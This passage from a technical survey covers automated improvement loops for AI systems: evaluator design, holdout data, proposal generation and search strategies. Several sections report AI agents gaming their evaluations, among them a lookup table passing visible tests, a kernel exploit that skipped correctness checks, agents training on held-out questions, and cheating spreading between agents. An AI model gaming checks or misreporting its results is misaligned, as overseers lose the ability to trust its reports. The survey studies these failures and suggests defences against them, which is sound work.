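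The fifth step is to measure the evaluator's noise by scoring an unchanged version several times, as if it were a new candidate. If those scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. With *s* = 0.002, that is about 0.0028, so a gain of 0.001 from one run is weak evidence of an improvement. An unchanged training recipe should be retrained with a new random seed each time, because rescoring the same trained model misses the variation between training runs. Once its gains had shrunk to the size of the noise, the loop in *Large Discovery Models* began repeating runs before trying anything new.

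Tests that need little time and hardware should run before those that need more. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, that speeds up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a graphics processor. Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute and occupies a GPU, so language models first check eight proposals, and the loop compiles and tests only the four most promising.

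The checkers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical accuracy, on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would score 50%. With so few examples, each figure could be off by about 15 points. That matters less than it would in a final test, because kernels must still pass when run on the GPU. A checker's mistake can reject a good candidate or waste a few minutes of GPU time, but it cannot get a broken kernel accepted.

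The last step is to reserve data for a final test. *MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) recommends a separate held-out set for the final report, because its own loop uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop, which can overstate the results. In the economics loop, the researcher assembled the held-out data only after the search had ended, so the agent could not find it, and used it for scoring only once. The model may still have learned about that period from its training data, so the paper calls such results "a guardrail rather than proof".

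The finished evaluator should be tested to confirm that it passes a known good solution and fails an empty or deliberately wrong one. In Meta's benchmark-writing loop, a version advances only if the agent's reference solution scores at least 0.9. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates an agent that attacks the evaluator with one that repairs it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts, such as a folder that appears to hold a leaked solution, and records whether agents open it. This gives only a lower limit on cheating, because an agent that finds some other shortcut is counted as honest.

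### A trading loop with a single-use holdout

Trading rules are harder to evaluate than language models. A model with a lower loss on new text is usually better, but a trading rule that did well on past prices may just have been lucky. In *Hard to Fool*, Zhang (2026), an independent researcher formerly at the investment firms BlackRock and PIMCO, describes a loop designed around this problem. A language model proposes rules, but only trusted code can decide whether a rule is any good.

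The model fills in a short structured document instead of writing code. The document states a hypothesis and a reason for it. The hypothesis can contain only an entry time, a signal built from approved measurements and one of two types of options trade, and the system rejects anything else. In an earlier version the model wrote Python, which needed a sandbox and still let candidates do things the evaluator was not designed to handle. With the restriction, the loop cannot test an idea that the format cannot express until a person extends the format.

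The system fixes the data periods, assumed costs, number of trials and acceptance rules before the first result, and changing any of them starts a new campaign. It also rejects duplicate and near-duplicate ideas before they use up a trial, so 50 trials test 50 distinct ideas and the reported number of attempts is accurate.

The data is split into three chronological periods: discovery, validation and holdout. Discovery data is for trying many ideas. At most three that pass go on to validation, where the statistical test gets stricter as the shortlist gets longer. The ordinary loop then stops, and opening the holdout requires an explicit instruction from a person. The code writes a permanent receipt before it reads any holdout data, so even a run that crashes uses up the holdout. If a researcher could look at the results, adjust the rule and look again, the holdout would become another selection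 set.

To pass a stage, a rule must clear every gate. It must make money after costs, including at higher assumed costs, and it must have traded often enough, over enough weeks. Where the data covers several years, it must not lose money in any of them. It must also pass a bootstrap test, in which the code redraws the trading weeks at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and checks that the average profit is above zero in at least 95% of the redraws. A ranking score is used only to choose between rules that have already passed, because a single combined score would let one spectacular month make up for a failure elsewhere.

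Every proposal, refusal, crash and result goes into an append-only record. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and the campaign stops. Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every later entry, so the latest hash also has to be stored where they cannot change it.

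The clearest result was the rejection of a trade that the model proposed in its thirteenth run on options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The trade, meant for Mondays and Tuesdays, collects a payment up front and loses money if the fund falls too far by the end of the day. The gap between two agreed prices, which traders call the width, limits the possible loss.

| Stage | Period | Trades | Average profit per trade, % of width | Sharpe ratio |
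|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 to August 2025 | 221 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 to February 2026 | 43 | 4.82 | 3.34 |
| Holdout | February to August 2026 | 72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The Sharpe ratio compares profit with its ups and downs by dividing the average return, above that of a safe investment, by the standard deviation of returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a strategy with a yearly ratio of 3 would lose money in about one year in 700, and one with a ratio of 0.26 in about two years in five. The rule still made a small profit on the holdout and passed eight of nine gates, but it lost money in one half of the period, and the system rejected it.

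If these ratios are annualized, an estimate from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. The holdout is therefore too short to show whether the rule had a small advantage, none at all, or one that disappeared when the market changed. It does show that trusting a validation ratio above 3 would have been unsafe.

The gates also missed some errors. One strategy passed every validation gate, but 56% of its profit came from general market movement. Of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin bets, the only one that passed used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. In another campaign, Zhang used up a holdout before measuring the trading costs that the result depended on.

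More data would not have caught the bitcoin error, because a rule that uses information from the future will do well in every period. Zhang cites a test by Gençay in which a planted rule of this kind, with a Sharpe ratio of 35, passed two standard statistical checks for overfitting. Someone has to work out what information was available when each candidate made its prediction, and restricting the vocabulary makes this manageable.

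### How selection spreads an exploit

Suppose one candidate in 200 contains an exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate. A loop that tries 100 candidates has a 39% chance of finding the exploit, and a loop that tries 500 has a 92% chance. The candidate with the exploit then becomes the incumbent. No legitimate candidate can replace it, and later candidates inherit the exploit because the proposer starts from the incumbent's code.

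Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a search gaming its visible tests. They asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, such as a database and a C compiler. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the held-out tests, which combined those features. In one run, an early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search replaced it with a lookup table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

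Such blatant exploits were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, agents built features that passed their individual tests but failed in combination. Adding tests of combined features to the visible tests cut the gap between visible and held-out pass rates from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured what happens as a search gets longer. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, which the researchers later placed in full training workloads. The share of tasks that showed a gain on the agent's own measure but none in the full workload was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. Some of these gains may be real speed-ups too small to matter in a larger program, so the figures may not count only cheating, but much of the apparent progress in the later steps was still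 of no use.

Asking the agent to check itself was unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had it review its history for signs of hacking whenever its score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

The best-known case is Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, the predecessor of the kernel loop described above. In February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had matched or beaten the standard PyTorch version on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, but a few kernels appeared to run more than 50 times faster.

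Some of the fastest kernels turned out to be bogus. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February that a user examining the kernels had found the system cheating the evaluation. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

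The design let such an exploit spread easily. For each new batch of proposals, the system showed its language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models could learn from the progression. A fake kernel that had passed would come last, as the best example. An archive also supplied successful kernels as examples for related tasks.

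Sakana's revised paper of September 2025 shows how much flawed tasks can inflate an average. Lange and colleagues' newer system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Their replacement benchmark tests kernels under varied starting conditions and input settings and measures running time in several ways, so a kernel can no longer pass by fitting a single case.

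Agents have become much stronger since then, and the problem has continued. Li and colleagues report that agents in PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can improve a language model, built training data around the held-out questions, and that some submitted a different model from the one assigned. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR saw agents stop training the moment the loss reached its target. METR needed the speedrun's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from real ones.

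A coding model in training at Poolside improved by 20% on a software benchmark over a weekend, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, says that the team suspected a hack because the model had not improved as sharply on other benchmarks. The team traced the gain to project history left in the test environments.

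*BenchShield* found reward hacking in 314 of the 456 agent runs it examined (69%), and 80 of those 314 contained more than one exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes many of the year's cases as apparently deliberate, with exploits that took more steps than earlier ones.

Agents can also game the metric in loops that modify the agent itself, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but selection does not always make reward hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reward hacking on GPU kernels declined from one generation of self-improving agents to the next, although the selection score did not measure it. The experiment used one score for each agent to optimise in its own work and a separate score to select between agents. This may have helped, but the experiment does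 not show which changes caused the decline.

### Looking for one bad command in hundreds

If an evaluator can't block every exploit, another model can look for cheating in the record of what the agent did. HackBench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, tests how well this works. It contains 169 agent runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every run includes some cheating. Agents cheated on their own in 41 of the runs. In the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into the record of an ordinary run and changed the later output to match.

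The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters of text, but only one cheating command. Some cheats, such as a made-up results file, are easy to recognise once found, but others look like normal research, such as reporting only the best checkpoint when the task asked for the final one.

The monitoring model has to identify the cheating commands. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that are flagged. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 of 64.88, precision of 69.68 and recall of 72.64. Six of the eight models scored below 53, and the lowest scored 32.33.

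These scores measure how well a monitor locates the cheating, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. A monitor that flags the right run but the wrong command gets no credit, although its warning would be enough to hold back a candidate. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. It may also leave out the subtlest natural cheats, because a language model did the first screening for them.

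The agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it, which is one reason the researchers had to insert so many examples. A clear prohibition is therefore worth including, though it can't replace a protected evaluator. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models used as monitors are worst at detecting cheats that depend on the meaning of the task, and that they do better when shown more honest runs for comparison. An improvement loop's log can usually supply these runs.

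### When agents see each other's shortcuts

An exploit can also spread when agents read one another's work, even if none of them starts from the exploit's code. The main evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), a preprint by a researcher at Harvard Business School. In its 17 experiments, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete.

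Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file showing its teammates' submissions from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These two figures come from teams whose records filled up as the agents worked. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, which could explain part of the difference. To vary only the number of accepted cheats, Vaid also wrote some of the records in advance. With the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Accepted cheats do lead to more cheating, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how often agents cheat to begin with.

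Much of that starting rate came from one sentence in the prompt, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Agents can apparently take an innocent description of the acceptance rule as permission to cheat.

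Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. Agents may learn the method just from seeing the code. This matters for improvement loops because most deliberately keep a memory of failures. It may be safer to record that an exploit failed, and why, without keeping its code where the proposer can read it, though Vaid left that remedy for future research.

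Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context between tasks therefore seems to remove most of the carryover.

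Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But in the study by Hu and colleagues, which used other exploits and older versions, Anthropic's models were more susceptible. After seeing ten submissions from an agent trained to hack, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks 84.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4% of the time. So a model's good record in one set-up is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

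Hu and colleagues also found that exploits could survive when a system chose between several candidates. Code review let fewer exploits through, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Warnings worked much better before acceptance than after. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been recorded as accepted.

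### Tests, simulators, judges and people

Most evaluators combine a few basic methods, which fail in different ways.

| Method | Cost per candidate | Noise | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Low once written | Almost none for correctness, more for speed | The candidate passes the tests and fails on cases they leave out |
| Simulator | Low to high, depending on detail | Depends on random seeds and the number of scenarios | The candidate exploits something the simulator gets wrong |
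| Learned judge | Moderate, at least one model call | Verdicts vary with the model and prompt | The judge accepts convincing but wrong work |
| Human review | Highest | Reviewers disagree and get tired | Nobody has time to read most of the work |

Even an excellent test suite can miss a whole class of errors. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed all of the more than 900 programs in a standard test suite. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests, the compiler passed 97.8% of the feature tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The standard suite checked only valid programs, so nothing during development had revealed the problem.

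A simulator's errors are harder to spot because its output looks like real experience. Zhang's trading loop is a simulator that replays past prices and assumes a cost for each trade. One of its strategies would pass every gate only if the cost of entering a trade stayed below a threshold between 0.5% and 1% of the width. The simulation can't show whether real costs are that low, so someone has to measure them in the market.

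Learned judges can detect problems that a score doesn't reveal. In Meta's benchmark-writing loop, the test-taking agents got nearly perfect scores on one version of the benchmark, which made its tasks look too easy. A judge found that the answers had leaked into files the agents could read. Judges are also good at detecting obvious cheating in short programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a language-model judge so effective in clear cases that held-out tests added little.

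That seems to contradict *SpecBench*, where held-out tests exposed the failures. The difference is probably due to program size. A judge can spot a stored answer in a short solution, but a 30,000-line database program may contain no suspicious line, only parts that do not work together. Held-out tests therefore matter more for longer programs.

Human review is best for deciding whether a gain is legitimate, as METR found on the speedrun, but it has to be selective. At 200 words a minute, the median HackBench transcript would take about 15 hours to read. A practical arrangement is to run tests on every candidate, use a judge on those about to be accepted, and have people read only the accepted changes, starting with any that came with a sudden jump in the score. In autoresearch's early run, that would have meant reading 15 edits instead of 83.

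## Generating candidate changes

An early Autoresearch run discarded 68 of its 83 experiments. A good evaluator keeps bad changes out, but it doesn't improve the next proposal. Whoever sets up the loop has to decide how much the proposer may change at once, what information it gets about earlier attempts and failures, and whether it must explain why a change should work.

### How GEPA turns failures into a new prompt

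GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is an improvement loop for prompts, designed for systems that call a language model several times with a separate prompt for each call. One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. It searches once, summarises the results, and then writes a second search query. The original prompt for that second query contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

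One round of GEPA works like this:

1. The loop picks an earlier version of the system to build on, not necessarily the best one.
2. It picks one prompt to change, taking the prompts in turn.
3. It runs the system on three training examples and keeps the inputs, outputs and reasoning.
4. The evaluator returns a score and written feedback for each example. In the Wikipedia system, the feedback lists the pages that the search still has to find.
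5. A language model reads the current prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
6. The loop runs the new version on the same three examples. If the score rises, the version joins the archive and the loop scores it on a larger selection set. Otherwise the loop discards it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection set, a score that tends to be optimistic.

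The written feedback matters most in step 5, because a list of missing pages shows what the query should have looked for, whereas a score of zero shows only that the answer was wrong. The model is also told to write down facts about the task that it may not have next time, along with any strategy that seems to generalise. In the Wikipedia system, the new prompt explained that the first search usually covers only one part of the question. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question asked about the whole region, the second query should name the region.

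Three examples are too few to show that a prompt is better. If the old and new prompts each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the new one would still score higher on three examples about 34% of the time. The small test is meant to save money. Testing a proposal that gets rejected takes six runs of the system, while scoring a version on the full selection set takes another 300 in the Wikipedia case.

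Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per benchmark, compared with about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning beat GEPA only on a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total optimisation cost of $86. MIPROv2, an older prompt optimiser, reached 58.7 with a similar number of runs.

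### How much to change at once

GEPA changes one prompt at a time, which makes it easier to explain why the score moved. If a candidate combines a change that raises the score by 0.003 with one that lowers it by 0.004, the loop discards both. But some changes work only together, such as a deeper network with a lower learning rate, and a loop that tests them separately may reject both.

GEPA can also combine two versions that improved different prompts. This raised the average score for GPT-4.1 mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it for Qwen3-8B from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect the loop merged versions at the wrong time for Qwen3-8B, because they used the same settings for both models.

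A stronger proposer can decide for itself how much to change. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) let a coding agent improve the harness around another model and choose freely between a local edit and a complete rewrite. After several candidates in a row made results worse, the agent worked out from the logs that it had combined separate changes. It then tried to isolate the cause and moved to safer edits.

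Whether a model returns only the changed lines or the whole file may also matter. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compared the two formats on one programming problem with the same model. Earlier lines brought back with different numbers made up 20% of the changed lines when the model wrote line edits, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. This suggests that line edits encourage adjusting constants, although a rewrite also changes more lines, which lowers the percentage by itself.

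The starting code also limits what the proposer finds. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) started a loop from either one large function or several small ones, and compared the best of five runs with human entries in two online machine-learning contests. On house prices, the single function beat 75.6% of entries and the small functions beat 54.6%. In the other contest, the small functions beat 86.6% and the single function 72.7%, though the two starting points had almost identical average accuracy. With only five runs each, some of these differences may be luck.

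### What the proposer sees

Lee and colleagues tested how much history a proposer needs. Their proposer is an agent that uses ordinary command-line tools to search a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once. In the most demanding task, the agent read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

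On a text-classification task, the loop reached a median accuracy of 34.6% when given only code and scores, 34.9% when also given summaries written by a language model, and 50.0% when given the full logs. A harness can fail because of something it stored many steps earlier, and a summary written in advance may leave out the detail that explains the failure. This comparison covers a single task, and reading logs at this scale adds to the cost of each proposal.

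Showing the proposer more examples of failure does not always lead to better changes. Nie and colleagues showed it one, three or five examples before each change to a prompt. With larger groups, progress was often faster at first but then levelled off, and the best number differed between tasks. They also had a model write programs that play Atari games, revising each program after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Longer stretches worked better in four of the eight games, and single moves in the other four. A short trial on the actual task is therefore safer than copying another loop's settings.

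### Language models against classical optimisers

Critics of autoresearch said that classical optimisers could already do its job. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine optimisers on the autoresearch task. Each had 24 hours of GPU training time and three runs with different random seeds.

Eight of the nine could change only 14 settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, within ranges the researchers chose. The ninth could change anything in the training script. Its language model received the best script so far and the results of earlier experiments, and returned a complete new script with one line explaining the change.

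TPE, a classical method, splits past settings into those that scored well and those that scored badly, then tries new ones that resemble the good group. CMA-ES, also classical, draws settings from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that score well. SMAC predicts scores from past results with a set of decision trees, while LLAMBO does this with a language model. Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model.

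| Method | Language model | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code editing | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
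| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

The scores are averages over the three seeds, and every method started from about 0.991. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing falls short of the best classical methods even with Opus 4.6. But the gap between code editing and TPE is 0.0002, while TPE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0019 between seeds, so the two are effectively tied. The result still supports the critics, since TPE did about as well without a language model.

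A trial runs out of memory when the proposed network exceeds the 80 GB GPU memory limit. LLAMBO failed about as often as random search, even though its prompts included the earlier failures. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid settings that crashed. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding these failures matters more than trying a wide variety of settings.

Crashes explain only part of the ranking. A crash takes less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. SMAC did well despite failing on more than a third of its trials. The agent limited to the 14 settings almost never crashed but finished last, because it hardly changed the settings it started with. A high failure rate is probably best read as a sign that the proposer isn't learning from its results.

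In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes the settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, it also passes its proposal to a language model, along with the centre and width of the distribution it samples from and how the settings vary together. The model also receives the five best results and the last 20 trials, and may replace the proposal. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whether or not the model replaced its proposal.

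In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long attention windows throughout the network. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits GPU hardware better, and shortened the windows, which reduces memory use. It also raised a learning rate, and the trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES could have learned to make such changes only by trial and error.

The language model made almost every replacement it could, but its proposals were no more likely than the other trials to produce an improvement. In the same run, it chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements. Its proposals may have helped indirectly by moving CMA-ES to a better region. When Qwen3.5-27B was given more control and chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

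Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, with three seeds each. That is reasonable evidence of an advantage on this one task. The comparison matched only GPU time and left out the time and money spent on language models. Unlike autoresearch's agent, the models also had no tools and could not look up papers.

Newer models could change this ranking. The study tested no OpenAI models and predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Code editing improved from 0.9910 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.9770 with Opus 4.6 (lower is better), while Centaur did about as well with the 0.8-billion-parameter model as with Qwen3.5-27B. A stronger model therefore helps more when it edits code. But the gains were uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.9826, no better than Qwen3.5-27B, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote scripts that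 failed in at least 87% of trials.

### Choosing a proposal before paying for a run

Proposals get worse as a loop runs out of easy improvements. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind leading machine-learning papers. In the first two iterations, 70% of changes helped. From the sixth iteration on, 43% helped, and the average gain from those changes had fallen from 3.6% to 0.3%.

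One method, released in July 2026, generates five proposals at a time and runs only one. The five must cover different parts of the training recipe, such as the optimiser, the architecture and the data. Each proposal includes a description of the change, its exact implementation and a hypothesis about why it should help.

A language model then compares every pair of proposals twice, once in each order, because language models tend to favour whichever option comes first. A proposal gets a vote only if it wins both comparisons. The loop runs the proposal with the most votes. Five proposals make ten pairs, so each choice takes 20 judge calls.

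To test the judge, Ji and Ding collected 366 pairs of past changes whose results they knew. In 296 of them, the two changes started from the same code, and one had worked while the other had not. In the rest, both had worked and the judge had to pick the larger gain. Without any history, the judge was right in 82.8% of its verdicts early in a run, but in only 56.9% once the loop had accepted three or more changes. It also gave a verdict more often, on 85% of late pairs compared with 76% of early ones.

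Showing the judge some history helped, but the form of that history mattered:

| What the judge sees of past attempts, late in a run | Pairs with a verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 56.9% |
| The full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| A model's reflections on past attempts | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary by a language model | 78% | 80.9% |
| Only attempts similar to the two proposals | 77% | 83.5% |

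In the best version, a small text-matching model finds earlier attempts that resemble each proposal. The judge sees one line per attempt, giving the change and whether it worked. Adding the recorded reasons for failures lowered accuracy to 80.6%. If accuracy stayed near 82.8% until the third accepted change, the overall figures imply that only about a fifth of the verdicts came late in a run. The lead over summaries would then be one or two pairs, but the improvement over no history is far too large to be a matter of so few pairs.

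This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that full logs work best, but their agent searched the logs and chose what to read, while Ji and Ding put the full history into the judge's prompt. The tasks also differ, because a proposer has to work out a repair and a judge only chooses between two ideas.

Ji and Ding then tried the method in live loops. On nanochat, each loop ran 100 experiments of 30 minutes, with five seeds. The ordinary loop lowered its score by 7.1% (lower is better). Asking for five proposals and running the first lowered it by 6.9%, so extra proposals did not help without a way to choose among them. Letting the judge choose increased the reduction to 8.4%, and adding the memory of similar attempts increased it to 10.7%.

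On an image-classification task, the full method improved accuracy by 2.85%, compared with 2.10% for the ordinary loop. On a forecasting task, it cut the error by 54.0%, compared with 40.1%. It did better than the ordinary loop in nine of ten runs across the two tasks. The comparison counts training runs but not the extra calls to language models. Twenty short calls add little to a training run that takes half an hour on a GPU, but they would not be worthwhile if each evaluation took two seconds.

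A stated hypothesis makes proposals easier to judge. When Ji and Ding removed the hypothesis and the implementation, the judge's late accuracy fell from 83.5% to 70.2%. They removed both together, so the hypothesis alone may matter less. The test also doesn't show that writing a hypothesis leads to better ideas, because another model wrote the hypotheses afterwards, without seeing the results. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) requires each proposal to give its evidence, the expected direction of the score, the risks and a plan for undoing the change. The expected direction is useful later, because a gain that happens for the wrong reason deserves a closer look.

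### Repeated code and badly tuned constants

Even a loop with a rising score can waste much of its effort restoring code it deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each on mathematical and programming problems, using four search systems and five models. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines typically returned five iterations after they were deleted, and their share of added lines grew over time in 118 runs.

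In one program, for example, a cooling rate was lowered from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored to the old value a few iterations later, deleted, and restored again. Some repeats are reasonable, since a line can be right in one version and wrong in another. The main text describes the repeated lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the same figure also includes lines with changed numbers and comment-only lines, so the share of exact copies may be lower.

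Changing constants was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that made a program more efficient or replaced its core algorithm. They were 3.6 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library, but that figure comes from 104 edits, and the model that labelled the edits was least reliable on this category.

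Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants with a classical optimiser. A language model picked out the constants and suggested ranges, and the optimiser then had 24 evaluations. This improved 22 of 36 programs. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best score from the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, a run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

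Tuning could not have replaced those runs entirely, because the language model first had to write the intermediate program. But after it found a good structure, an optimiser could have done the work of many of its later proposals in 24 evaluations.

### Choosing a proposer and keeping records

If the possible changes can be listed as settings with sensible ranges, and the budget allows dozens of runs, a classical optimiser such as TPE should go first. It needs almost no compute beyond the runs and gives a baseline that a language model has to beat. When each run is expensive, adding a small language model to CMA-ES takes little extra compute to try, but the optimiser should choose most of the trials.

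Neither approach suits training runs that take hundreds of GPU hours, because a loop may get only a few attempts. For these runs, *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on the results of smaller experiments to work out how the best settings change with scale. The best settings for a small model may not be the best for a large one, so copying them isn't enough.

Letting the agent edit code freely is worthwhile when the useful changes can't be listed in advance, such as a new algorithm, a missing component or an outside library. It also requires a model that can reliably write working code. A sensible approach is for the agent to change the structure and an optimiser to then tune the constants. This tests a new design more fairly, since it may lose at first only because the constants suited the old design. At five minutes a run, 24 tuning runs take two hours, so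 only promising designs should get them. Neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Pelleriti and colleagues tested these two steps together as a complete loop.

The loop should store every attempt, including crashes, with the version it started from, the exact change, the hypothesis, the score and the full log. A proposer that can search files can use the logs, with the code of known exploits removed, to diagnose failures. A judge needs only short records of similar attempts. A list of deleted lines would also let the loop flag proposals that restore them, though Pelleriti and colleagues only suggest this kind of filter.

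A failed attempt should not rule out related ideas. In one of Ji and Ding's runs, lowering weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 failed, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps worked at every step. A simple rule that chose whichever proposal looked less like past failures was right in only 47.8% of its late choices, about the same as chance.

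## Organising the search and spending the budget

A loop needs a rule for choosing which earlier version to build on, and someone has to decide how many separate runs will share the budget. Autoresearch has one run that always builds on the current best version. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a large archive of programs and draws on several at once. In 2026 experiments, the simpler methods often did about as well, though some tasks benefited from a long search.

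### Four ways to search

```
independent samples:
    repeat: candidate = propose(task)
    return the best candidate

single incumbent:
    repeat: candidate = propose(incumbent)
            if candidate is better: incumbent = candidate

tree:
    repeat: parent = choose_node(tree)
            add propose(parent) to the tree, linked to parent

archive:
    repeat: parent, examples = sample(archive)
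            add propose(parent, examples) to the archive
            delete programs that are weak or too similar to others
```

Independent samples all start from the task description, so they can run at the same time but cannot build on one another. Keeping a single incumbent lets each gain build on the last, but the search then follows only one line of descent.

A tree keeps every version, so the loop can return to an earlier one when a branch stops improving. A common rule for choosing a node adds a bonus to each node's average score, and the bonus shrinks as the loop makes more proposals from that node. AIDE, a system for machine-learning competitions, uses tree search.

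An archive holds a limited number of programs and is meant to keep them varied. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) uses one to search for programs that shorten prompts. It divides the archive into six separate populations, called islands, each with 48 cells. A program's cell depends on how complex its code is and how much it shortens the text, and each cell keeps only its best program. A simple program therefore competes only with similar programs, and can survive even if a complicated one scores higher. At fixed intervals, each island copies its best programs to two neighbouring islands.

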